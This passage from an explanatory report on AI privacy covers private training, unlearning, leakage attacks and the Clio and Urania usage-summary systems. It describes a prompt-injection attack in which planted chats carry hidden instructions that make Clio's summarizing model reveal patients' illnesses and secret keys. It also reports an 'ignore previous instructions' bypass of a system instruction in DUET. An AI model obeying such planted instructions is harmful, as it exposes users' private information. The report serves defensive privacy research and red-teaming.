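Most of the knowledge was already lost at an epsilon of 100, which offers no meaningful formal protection. The privately generated text still resembled the originals in style and structure, so a developer judging it by appearance would have missed the loss. Private fine-tuning directly on the original records did only slightly better, which suggests private learning itself is the main obstacle.

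These experiments test whether a model learns facts it has never seen. Much alignment training instead teaches a model to use what it already knows, and private synthetic instructions may work better for that. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to make them. The developer privately fine-tunes a generator on users' instructions and has it write many new ones. The developer then counts, with added noise, how common different kinds of instruction are in the real data and selects synthetic instructions in similar proportions.

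DP-RFT trains a generator without showing it any real conversations. The generator writes synthetic chats, and a program inside the protected data store measures how similar each one is to the private records. The program limits each record's contribution, adds noise and returns only a score, which serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues report that the resulting text is more faithful and useful than text from an earlier method that only prompts an unmodified model. But a score for general similarity will probably reward an ordinary conversation more than one that resembles a single unusual case.

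Private training can also make a generator harder to control. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) found that its generator lost much of its ability to follow instructions under private training, and used reinforcement learning to restore it. Developers need this ability if they want to request, for example, 500 conversations about dangerous doses instead of a random sample.

### Private training on preferences

Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to direct preference optimization on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. After ordinary training, a three-billion-parameter model shifted toward the preferred reply in 64 percent of test pairs. After training with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 16, it did so in 55 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

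They got much better results by protecting only the choice between the two replies. The texts determine the line along which an example pushes the weights, and the person's choice determines the direction along that line. Their method randomly rescales the training objective for each example so that a single push reveals little about the choice, while the pushes remain correct on average. With an epsilon of 1, the model reached 63.6 percent, compared with 64.8 percent for ordinary training in the same experiments.

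This would help a contractor who rates replies to public questions about abortion and wants to keep their opinions private, but not the man with Huntington's disease, whose secret is in the prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the same objection and aims to protect the prompt, both replies and the rater's choice together.

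In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) protect all of these by producing new preference data. They privately train small reward models on the real preferences, have a language model write several replies to public prompts, and use the reward models to pick the best and worst reply to each prompt. They then had GPT-4o judge how often models trained on these pairs or on the real data beat the reply that people had preferred. On Anthropic's dataset, Pythia 2.8B won 38.7 percent of the time after ordinary training on the real data, 37 percent after private training on it at an epsilon of 2, and 56.5 percent after training on the synthetic pairs at the same epsilon.

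Private training on the real data reduced performance very little here. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, but most of the improvement came from the supervised stage, where the model learned to answer like an assistant. It can learn this from every example, so noise does little to disrupt it. On another dataset, the stronger Llama 3 8B lost more, falling from 59.1 to 45.8 percent at an epsilon of 4.

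The high score for synthetic data depends heavily on the model that wrote the replies. When the researchers replaced the Qwen generator with a Llama one, the score for a third model, Qwen 3 4B, fell from 86.5 to 51.7 percent. They report that their method still beat private training on real data when both used the same generator or the same prompts.

Gao and Yang also ran a membership test on Qwen 3 4B, in which an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC was 0.735 after ordinary training on real data, 0.70 after private training at an epsilon of 4, and 0.51 with the synthetic pairs. Private training at this epsilon did little against this attack, though the result is within what the guarantee allows.

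### Whether private training loses the cases overseers need

The most serious objection to differential privacy is that it limits what a model can learn from rare cases, which are often the ones overseers most want to correct. If only one conversation shows the model recommending a lethal dose, a strict guarantee requires the trained model to behave almost as if that conversation did not exist. Feldman's argument that accurate models sometimes have to memorize rare examples raises the same concern.

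Clipping may make this worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that unusual names and numbers produce especially large gradients, because the model assigns them low probability, and that clipping therefore shrinks those gradients the most. They have not established that this is the cause. Whatever the cause, private synthetic text began to help on the news questions only when a fact appeared in about 600 records, and a dangerous fault may never appear in that many.

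Current training methods lose more knowledge than the privacy guarantee requires. Epsilons add up across records, so an epsilon of 10 per record places practically no limit on what a model may learn from 200 records together. Better methods could recover much of the lost knowledge without weakening the guarantee for any individual. They could not recover a lesson found in only one record, because a strict guarantee rules that out.

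Defenders of private training reply that public pretraining already supplies much of the necessary knowledge. For example, a model can learn safe doses from medical textbooks and use private conversations only to learn when to apply them. In support, Ramesh and colleagues found no significant damage to GPT-J's existing knowledge from private fine-tuning. The argument is weaker for a new fault in the developer's own model, since no public text describes it.

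Larger batches also help because they make the noise smaller relative to what many examples have in common. Sinha and McKenna recommend training a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual, and VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. But Liu and colleagues got the poor results above even with batches 16 times larger than in ordinary training, which took about 5.3 times as much computation. Larger batches also do little to help the model learn from a single conversation, because the limit on that conversation's influence stays the same regardless of batch size.

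A more promising response is to write synthetic cases based on known types of failure. Suppose a reviewer finds the conversation about the lethal dose and records only that the model approved a dose without asking about other medicines. A language model could write 500 cases with different illnesses, drugs and families, and a pharmacist could check the answers. The developer could then train on them without clipping or noise, so a fault seen once could influence the model as much as the developer wanted.

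This method has no formal guarantee, because the reviewer's description comes from a real conversation and could include too much of it. Someone also has to find the fault first. But the method uses the confidential text to search for failures rather than to train the model. A few people can read a few conversations under controls, and the model never has to learn anything about the man or his brother.

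## Removing data from a trained model

Suppose the man with Huntington's disease withdraws his consent after a developer has trained a model on his conversation. The developer can delete the chat from its logs, but it can't find and erase it in the model, because training spreads each example's effect over weights that also encode other things the model has learned. The developer can instead retrain the model without the chat, retrain only the part trained on it, adjust the existing weights to weaken the chat's influence, or leave the weights alone and block outputs that repeat it. Each option usually costs less than the one before but gives weaker assurance.

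### The standard of success

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines successful unlearning by comparison with retraining. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as training from scratch without the deleted examples. The definition compares distributions because training is random, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the distributions. One version limits this difference with the inequality that defines differential privacy, but applies it to the unlearned and retrained models and requires it to hold in both directions.

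A retrained model would still have general knowledge about Huntington's, so a model that the developer has made refuse every question about the disease fails the standard, even though it would score perfectly on a test that checks only whether the old answers are gone. The standard also covers skills. If a developer trained a model on mathematical solutions without permission, unlearning them must remove any improvement in reasoning that the model would not have had without them.

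### Retraining all or part of the model

Retraining from scratch meets the standard by definition, but it is often too expensive. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that thousands of people might ask for deletion, and that California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension. A developer can handle many requests in one retraining run. If the chat entered only in post-training, the developer can also restart from the version saved before that stage and redo only post-training, which takes much less computation.

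Even a retrained model may reproduce text that the developer removed. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted these sequences from the data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40 percent of them. Some of these sequences had near copies or overlapping fragments elsewhere in the data, and others were easy to predict, such as sequences of numbers. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent. The developer must therefore check the man's other chats too, as it must when it excludes a conversation before training.

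SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training reduces the computation needed for exact removal. The developer divides the data into subsets, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. As *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) explains, a deletion then requires retraining only the model whose subset contained the record. With 20 subsets, one request takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. But 100 requests spread at random would probably affect all 20 subsets, so a developer that collects requests and handles them together would save little. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers cannot apply SISA to a model that has already been trained without it, such as Llama 3 405B.

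Other designs also prepare for deletion in advance. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) gives an exact rule for a special class of networks whose weights solve equations built from sums over the data, so the effect of a deletion can be calculated. Ordinary language models don't belong to this class. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found that ordinary training entangles memorized natural text with general language ability, which makes the text hard to remove later. Their design assigns each training sequence its own set of neurons, which are active whenever that sequence recurs. Memorized text then tends to collect in neurons that the developer can later remove. A model with about a billion parameters trained this way still learned general language well.

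Deletion may even require a developer to keep more information. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that two different datasets can produce the same model, even though removing the same examples from each should result in very different models. A developer that has only the trained model and the examples to remove can't tell which result is right. Deleting training logs early to protect users may therefore make later removal requests harder to honor.

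### Adjusting the weights or blocking the output

Approximate methods change the existing model with a short burst of extra training. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. Developers usually combine it with normal training on data they want to keep. The combined objective, called gradient difference, is

*L*(θ) = −*L*_forget(θ) + *L*_retain(θ)

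where θ stands for the weights, *L*_forget is the loss on the text to remove and *L*_retain is the loss on the text to keep. Minimizing *L* pushes the first loss up and the second down. But a loss has no upper limit, so the program can go on lowering *L* by making the unwanted text ever less probable, even after this has begun to damage the rest of the model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) addresses this problem. It treats the unwanted text as a rejected reply, as direct preference optimization does, but uses no preferred reply. Its objective is bounded, so the training updates shrink once the text has become improbable enough.

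Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. RMU pushes the activations in certain layers toward a random direction when the model processes unwanted text, and keeps them close to their original values for other text. The model then handles the unwanted subject badly, but not necessarily in the way a model that never saw the text would.

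A developer can filter a model's replies or add a hidden instruction not to discuss a subject, but neither changes the weights. *DUET* (2026) tested such an instruction with questions about Harry Potter. The instruction cut the model's score from 39.99 to 4.52, but the score rose back to 37.62 when a user told the model to ignore previous instructions.

### Benchmarks and what they measure

The two best-known benchmarks date from 2024. TOFU uses invented authors, so a model can't have been pretrained on information about them. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about all the authors, try to remove what it learned about some of them, and compare the result with a model trained only on the rest. MUSE uses news articles and books and applies six criteria, including whether the model still reproduces the removed text, whether it can still answer questions about the contents,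 and whether a membership test shows that it was trained on the text.

Both benchmarks include a retrained model for comparison, but researchers do not always use it. Yoon and colleagues report that several later studies using TOFU left it out and counted a method as successful if the old answers disappeared. MUSE uses the retrained model to measure privacy leakage, but for recitation and knowledge it treats a lower score as better. A method can therefore score well by suppressing answers that a retrained model would give.

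Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven removal methods on four criteria: whether the model lost the removed content, whether it kept its other knowledge, whether an outsider could notice that something had been removed, and whether the developer could show evidence of the removal. No method met all four on the TOFU benchmark. Gradient difference and RMU removed the content thoroughly but left signs that an outsider could detect. NPO left few such signs but badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

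To show that data has been removed, the developer computes a score from the old and new models. For each token of a text, the developer subtracts the log of the new model's probability from the log of the old model's, then averages the differences over the text. This average gap should be large for removed records and almost zero for retained ones. To improve on existing methods, Tiwary and colleagues train the model directly to widen the gap. They aim for an average of 6 per token, which makes a typical token about 400 times less probable than before. They then have the original model draft every answer, and they discard drafts with too large a gap.

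With these additions, almost all the methods did better on the benchmark. But the man has little reason to be satisfied, because the system still runs the original model, which was trained on his chat, and filters what it writes. The score, which only the developer can compute, also doesn't show whether a model has lost his record or the developer has trained it to score well.

### Removed content that comes back

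A brief round of further training often undoes approximate unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used six methods to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model. All six lowered its accuracy on the removed text. They then fine-tuned the model once on that text, and for two of the methods, accuracy returned to about 77 percent, compared with 78.9 percent originally. The model's internal representations had barely changed, which suggests that the methods had suppressed the content without erasing it.

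This test is less alarming for a private chat, because anyone who can fine-tune a model on the man's conversation already has the conversation. Fine-tuning on other text is a more realistic threat. Xu and colleagues found that related and even unrelated text also restored performance, though more slowly. This fits Zhang and Mireshghallah's finding that training on harmless facts made models reveal more email addresses.

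When Xu and colleagues processed up to 100 removal requests one after another, some settings damaged the model so badly that further training could not repair it. They found one case in which the content seemed to stay removed without wider damage, and describe that outcome as exceptionally hard to achieve.

Removed content can also return without any further training. People often compress open models by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that they run on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) gives an example in which a model retained about 89 percent of the removed knowledge after compression. This can happen because unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, to avoid harming the rest of the model. If a method moves a weight from 0.43 to 0.41, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.4 and erases the change.

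### Distillation into a fresh model

The most promising recent attempt at durable removal trains a new model to imitate one that has been through unlearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested why removal fails. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly identical. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model, because its weights still held information that its outputs did not show.

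A model trained from random weights on the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So the researchers suppressed Korean in a bilingual model with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a fresh model on its outputs. The fresh model resisted relearning far better than the suppressed one.

Training a fresh model takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried adding random noise to a copy of the suppressed model's weights, then repairing the copy by training it to imitate the suppressed model. More noise made the removal more durable but the repair longer. In tests on small models and artificial tasks, the strongest setting was as durable as retraining on filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the computation. They also tried to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber weapons from Gemma 2 2B. The method slowed relearning there too,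 but the model scored 4.88 percent lower on a general knowledge test. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they did too little repair training.

The language experiment also shows a weakness in defining unlearning by behavior alone. Matching the outputs of a retrained model may be enough when outsiders can only query the model, but not when they can download and fine-tune it.

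### A person's record and a dangerous capability

Lee and colleagues were trying to remove abilities, so their results apply only partly to removing a person's record. Nobody can list every text that helps a model understand toxic chemistry, because much of it is ordinary schoolwork. One of the main advantages of distillation is therefore that the developer needs to label only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. This advantage matters little for the man's chats, which the developer can list by account. Retraining without them gives a stronger guarantee than distillation and takes perhaps a quarter to two thirds more computation.

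The attacks and tests also differ. Someone who wants to restore a model's knowledge of pathogens can fine-tune it on published biology papers, so relearning from the removed material is a realistic threat. An attacker can't do the same with the man's chat, because no copy of it has been published. A multiple-choice weapons benchmark also can't detect whether one sentence about his brother is still in the weights. A method may fail at one task and succeed at the other, so a developer that claims to have deleted a user's data should not cite tests of dangerous capabilities as evidence.

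The goals of deleting data and removing a capability can conflict. After deletion, a model should behave like one retrained without the deleted texts. But that retrained model might still be able to perform the task that a developer removing a capability wants the model to fail at.

### What a comparison of old and new models reveals

Deletion can itself leak data if someone has both the old model and the new one, because the differences between them point to what the developer removed. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed this for exact removal. They fine-tuned a model on a full dataset, then started again from the same pretrained model and fine-tuned it without a tenth of the data. The attacker knows the beginning of a removed text and scores each possible next token as

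score = *p*_new × (*p*_old / *p*_new)^*w*

where *p*_old and *p*_new are the probabilities that the two models give the token, and *w* is above 1. Suppose that after the words "he was diagnosed with", the old model gives "diabetes" a probability of 0.3 and "Huntington's" 0.2, while the new model gives them 0.4 and 0.05. With *w* at 2, "diabetes" scores 0.225 and "Huntington's" scores 0.8. The old model alone would have led the attacker to the wrong disease. To avoid nonsense, the attacker considers only tokens that the old model found reasonably likely.

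The table shows how many of the removed texts each method completed exactly:

| Removed data | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Synthetic patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Most of the risk in the Llama test came from the old model, which the attacker could have used anyway. But in the Phi-1.5 test on news, deletion more than doubled the risk. The new model alone leaked very little, so exact removal does protect people against attackers who never had access to the old model.

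The attack requires token probabilities from both versions, which an attacker can get if the developer publishes the weights of both. A commercial service may withhold probabilities and retire the old model. It would also usually make many other changes between versions, which should make one person's deletion harder to detect. Wu and colleagues tested part of this idea by adding unrelated text when they trained the new model. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed reduced the attack's success only slightly. Adding noise during training worked better, but enough noise to remove most of the attacker's advantage also removed nearly all of the model's gains from fine-tuning.

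### The onion effect

Removing some people's records from a model's training data can make other people's records easier to detect. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) ran a membership test on image classifiers trained on 50,000 pictures, then removed the 5,000 pictures that the test detected most easily. At a very strict cutoff, the test had detected 1.5 percent of all the pictures but only 0.1 percent of the 45,000 that remained. After retraining without the 5,000, it detected 0.6 percent of the 45,000, about six times as many as before.

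The researchers ruled out a smaller dataset as the cause, because removing 5,000 random pictures had no such effect. Their explanation is that an unusual picture stands out less when the dataset also contains similar ones. For ten pictures that had become much more exposed, removing 25 well-chosen others produced more than half of the increase. An attacker who controlled several accounts could in principle expose a chosen victim by requesting the deletion of the records that hide the victim's data.

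Language models behave similarly. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* describes an experiment in which researchers extracted email addresses from a fine-tuned model, removed them from the training data, and repeated the fine-tuning. The same prompts then produced other addresses. New ones stopped appearing only after four rounds. The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses fairly high probability, so they were probably close to being extractable. Retraining on unchanged data produced fewer new addresses, so chance does not fully explain the effect. Unlike with the pictures, removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed others.

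Adding data can also make other people's data easier to extract. In one comparison, adding more addresses made those already in the data up to about 7.5 times as easy to extract. A developer therefore can't rely on an old leakage test once the training data has changed. For example, if the man deletes his chat, another Huntington's patient who had never been at risk might become the easiest to find.

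### Whether unlearning can do what policy asks

Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers expect too much of unlearning because they confuse removing data from a model with suppressing its outputs. A filter may stop a patient's story from appearing while his data stays in the weights. Retraining the model without his data removes it, but the new model may still infer his illness if a user supplies enough details about him and the model has learned from similar patients. Neither method controls what people do with an answer, and both can damage the model's knowledge of other subjects. Bogen and colleagues doubt that technical methods will improve much soon, and recommend that courts and regulators judge whether a developer made reasonable efforts.

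Part of this argument depends on what a deletion request is for. If the man objects to the use of his chat without consent, an inference drawn from other patients is arguably not a failure of deletion, because a model that never saw his chat could make it too. If he fears that his employer will learn of his illness, the source of the inference hardly matters to him. Bogen and colleagues recognize this difference. The law does not always require removal either. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results in Europe, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

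Yoon and colleagues share the complaint about confusion but propose keeping "unlearning" for deletion measured against retraining and using words such as "suppression" or "editing" for everything else. This would at least let users know what a company is promising, though it would not make the promise easier to keep. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness.

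The distillation results are the best technical answer to the pessimism of Bogen and colleagues, since they show that removal can resist relearning. But the results are about removing capabilities rather than specific data, and the method takes nearly as much compute as retraining.

The pessimism is most justified for data scattered across the web, where a developer may not be able to find every copy of someone's story. It is less justified for chats used only in post-training, because the developer knows which account they came from and can leave them out the next time it repeats that stage. It could therefore promise the man to remove his chat from its models by a certain date, provided it retires the old version and does not train the new one on text the old one generated.

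## Monitoring usage through aggregate summaries

A developer doesn't have to remove a conversation from a model that was never trained on it. Overseers can still learn from the conversation without reading it, because a program can sort millions of conversations into groups, describe each group, and count the conversations in it. Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, is the best-documented program of this kind. It reports the subjects of conversations fairly accurately, but it offers no formal guarantee of privacy, and researchers have extracted the illnesses of fictional patients from a local copy of it. Programs that do offer a formal guarantee produce much vaguer reports.

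### How Clio works

Tamkin and colleagues describe the process, which has five main steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. An embedding model converts each answer into numbers, and a standard algorithm called k-means uses them to sort the conversations into groups of similar ones, sometimes thousands of them.
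3. The program drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers from each remaining group, along with some from other groups for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence description, again under instructions to leave out private information.
5. Another model, the auditor, rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the program deletes those rated 1 or 2. A rating of 3 means that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

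The man with Huntington's disease might end up in a group of several hundred people asking about changing the dose of a medicine. An analyst would see the group's title, description and size, but not his messages. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that processing 100,000 conversations this way would cost about $49. A person who spent one minute on each would need almost 1,700 hours.

For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without two of its four privacy protections, the minimum group size and the privacy audit, and a few authorized employees can trace the results to individual accounts. The published evidence that Clio improves safety comes from this version. It found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Employees also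 used it to check the company's misuse classifiers, which had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their résumés and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

### Accuracy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic conversations on 20 subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right subject, compared with the 5 percent expected from guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84 percent. The researchers attribute this partly to overlapping categories and partly to lower-quality test data, because Claude tended to avoid writing such conversations. People also checked summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96 percent accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests.

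These tests measured how well Clio identifies what a conversation is about. Overseers more often want to know how the model behaved, and Anthropic warns against citing the 2024 figures to support findings about behavior. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will always find one. It may describe ordinary agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy", and the group's title can exaggerate this further because the instructions favor clear descriptions of harm. When outside researchers used the tool in 2026, Anthropic withheld all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had misled Claude.

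The size of a group is also a poor measure of how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics but are each assigned to only one group. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using the free-text descriptions to see what each category contains.

Anthropic acknowledges that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. A developer could have a few authorized reviewers check a random sample, as Anthropic did in 2024, and publish an error rate for each question. This would expose a few hundred conversations to human readers, but without such a check, outsiders have little reason to trust a report about the model's conduct.

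### What the privacy tests measured

Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on 5,000 conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10 percent of the original conversations and about 1.5 percent of the individual summaries. Almost all the group descriptions got the top rating, and none scored 3 or below.

These results depend on the auditor's accuracy. It correctly judged 98 percent of a test set of 1,237 descriptions, but the researchers had created the unsafe examples by inserting fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, into harmless descriptions. The test shows that the auditor recognizes this kind of information when it stands out, but provides much less evidence that it would catch combinations of ordinary details, such as an age, a symptom and a rare disease, that would identify someone to a person who already knew part of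 the story.

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested group summaries for verbatim leaks by planting canaries, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in 60 percent of 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the program summarized each group by quoting examples, canaries appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained them. Mehta then set a minimum group size of 25 and added a filter for identifying details. No canaries leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

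The filter probably prevented most of the leaks. If the groups were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 large ones had leaked in the first run. The filter also included patterns written to match the canaries, so the perfect result is unsurprising. Such a filter would miss a description like "a man whose brother refuses the Huntington's test". The experiment is better evidence that summaries should not quote users than that a filter makes quoting safe. Clio's summarizing model doesn't receive the original conversations, which removes the most direct route for such leaks.

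### Fixed labels

OpenAI analyzes ChatGPT usage with fixed labels rather than free-form descriptions. According to Annamalai and colleagues, software first removes identifying details, then five classifiers assign each chat labels from fixed lists of up to 333. OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from 100 users.

A label such as "health advice" contains nothing about the man's brother, and an attacker can't trick a summarizing model into revealing secrets if no such model is used. But an overseer finds only what someone thought to put on the list. A list written before GPT-5.1 would have had no label for calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model.

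Counts can also reveal information about individual users. If an attacker controls 99 of the 100 accounts in a published result, they can subtract their own labels to find the remaining user's. A rare combination of labels may point to one person. Annamalai and colleagues outline such attacks on OpenAI's system but have not carried them out.

### An attack with planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio. They assumed that the attacker can open several accounts, plant chats and read the published summaries. They also assumed that the attacker knows which models Clio uses, the minimum group size and a list of 47 diseases that the target might have. They ran the attack separately on each of 100 invented patients, whose chats they added to real conversations from WildChat.

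The attack exploits the minimum group size. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 similar chats. If the target's chat joins them, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description of it. Otherwise Clio drops the group. An attacker who sees a published description that matches the target can therefore infer that the target's chat is probably in the group. Instructions hidden in the planted chats make the summarizing model mention the illness.

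The 65 percent success rate that the researchers highlight came from a copy of Clio running on Qwen models. Clio's instructions were written for Claude, and with Claude models the attacker named the right disease for 39 percent of patients. Without seeing the summaries, another model guessed correctly for 22 percent from age, gender and one symptom. When the attacker answered only if a disease appeared in a matching summary, they named a disease for 17 percent of patients and were right every time.

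The attack succeeded less often as the number of chats grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it recovered the disease for 26 percent of patients among 1,000 chats, 8 percent among 10,000 and 2 percent among 100,000. The last figure represents only two patients, but the attacker read their diseases in the summaries rather than guessing.

Clio's first protection failed before the planted chats had any effect. Claude Haiku 3, the model that summarized individual chats, left the disease in 49 percent of its summaries and the patient's gender in 53 percent. This is consistent with the 1.5 percent that Tamkin and colleagues measured, because their scale counts a detail as private only if it could identify a person or a small group, and an illness mentioned without the patient's name usually couldn't.

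The auditor failed for the same reason. Across the four model families, the attack produced 163 summaries that revealed a patient's disease. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top rating. Its explanations were that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender are common details. That is a reasonable judgment of a summary read on its own, but the attacker already knows whom to look for.

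Human reviewers might do better, since a summary about one patient's symptoms would look odd in a report about thousands of users. The researchers tested a version of the attack that hid the disease in what looked like an unrelated request. With Claude models, only about 15 percent of these summaries contained the patient's age, gender or symptoms, and the attack still recovered nearly as many diseases as before.

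They also tried to recover secret access keys from 100 invented programming chats and succeeded in 56. The users in these chats had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made it more likely to survive the first summary.

### Whether the attack is realistic

In response to the findings, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned the attacker's assumed abilities. In August 2026 it published its threat model for data shared with outside researchers. Four outcomes count as harms under this threat model: linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about them, exposing a small group, and revealing an organization's private activity. The threat model assumes that the attacker is a competent outsider with public information, the most capable AI models and full knowledge of the method.

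The document also considers an attacker who plants conversations. The attacker would not know the researchers' question or the dates the study covers. The planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight group, and get past automated and human review. Anthropic accepts that such an attack could succeed, but argues that its difficulty is "far out of proportion to the reward".

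Anthropic also gave a privacy team at Imperial College London the threat model, the group descriptions from three outside studies and $1,000 in Claude credits. In two weeks, the team reidentified no one, but it linked one group to a popular open-source program because the description had kept some of the program's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

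The audit is useful evidence about the descriptions that Anthropic released, but it did not test planting, because the team received finished descriptions and could not add chats to the data behind them.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that neither the audit nor the threat model rules out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and use it to plant conversations. Anthropic's document discusses planted conversations and malicious researchers separately, but not an attacker who combines the two. The outside researchers had been working with Anthropic since February 2026, and their studies used conversations from April and May, so keeping the research questions secret would not have stopped them from planting conversations. The system's privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, perhaps millions. Annamalai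 and colleagues point out that, according to Anthropic's reports, malicious actors already use Claude on a large scale.

Random sampling is the strongest part of Anthropic's case. Suppose a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations. An attacker would have to plant about 20,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, which a determined attacker might manage. But the target's chat has only a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled, and the attacker can't change that. If the attack works 2 percent of the time when the target's chat is in the sample, it succeeds against one target in 20,000. Someone who discusses an illness in 100 chats is more exposed, with a 22 percent chance that at least one is in the sample.

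This makes targeting one particular person through one study a poor use of an attacker's effort. But it doesn't show that Clio's other protections work, and a developer that analyzed all its conversations instead of a sample would lose this defense. The argument that human reviewers would notice an attack is also weaker, because the disguised summaries looked so ordinary.

An experiment on the live system could largely settle the dispute. Anthropic could let a red team invent patients, plant chats through ordinary accounts and try to recover the patients' illnesses from the final reports. Only some attackers would know the study's question and dates. Random sampling would leave almost none of the patients' chats to attack, so the experimenters should force those chats into the sample and then multiply the success rate by the known chance of selection. If the attackers failed against every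 one of 300 patients, the true success rate for that attack would probably be below 1 percent. The experimenters should also report how many accounts and chats the attackers needed, and how many of them Anthropic's abuse detection stopped.

### Urania

Even a failed red-team attack leaves open the possibility that a better one would succeed. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a system from Google with a guarantee that doesn't depend on predicting attacks. It produces summaries like Clio's but satisfies differential privacy, the mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the output. It works as follows:

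1. A model summarizes each conversation separately, and an embedding model converts the summary into numbers.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centers of the groups. The program assigns each conversation to the nearest center but never publishes the assignments.
3. The program counts the conversations in each group, adds random noise to the count and skips groups that fall below a minimum.
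4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The program counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
5. Another model writes the group's description from these keywords alone.

The second, third and fourth steps each use private data and so have a privacy cost. The total is

ε = ε_clustering + ε_sizes + ε_keywords

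The last step uses no additional privacy budget because the model that writes the description is never given a conversation. For the same reason, a hidden instruction in a planted chat can't reach that model unless the instruction is on the keyword list. Building that list from private conversations does use additional budget, which was 1 in the main experiments.

Each conversation can change a keyword's count by at most one. At the strictest setting the researchers tested, the noise typically changes the count by about five, so a single mention of Huntington's disease would be impossible to distinguish from noise.

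The loss of detail was severe. The researchers ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many of the topics in the Clio-style summaries also appeared in Urania's. The totals below include the cost of the keyword list:

| Total epsilon | Topics covered | Approximate number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 90.7% | Not given |
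| 17 | 72.3% | 3,700 |
| 14 | 46.1% | 3,300 |
| 8 | 27.1% | Not given |
| 5 | 7.8% | 300 |

Even an epsilon of 5 is not very strict, since an attacker who saw a 1 percent chance that a conversation was in the data could become 60 percent sure. At that setting, Urania missed more than 90 percent of topics. Much of the loss comes from the private clustering, which finds fewer usable centers as the noise increases. The researchers could not tell which subjects disappeared. A developer with many more conversations should lose fewer topics, because the noise stays the same size while the counts grow.

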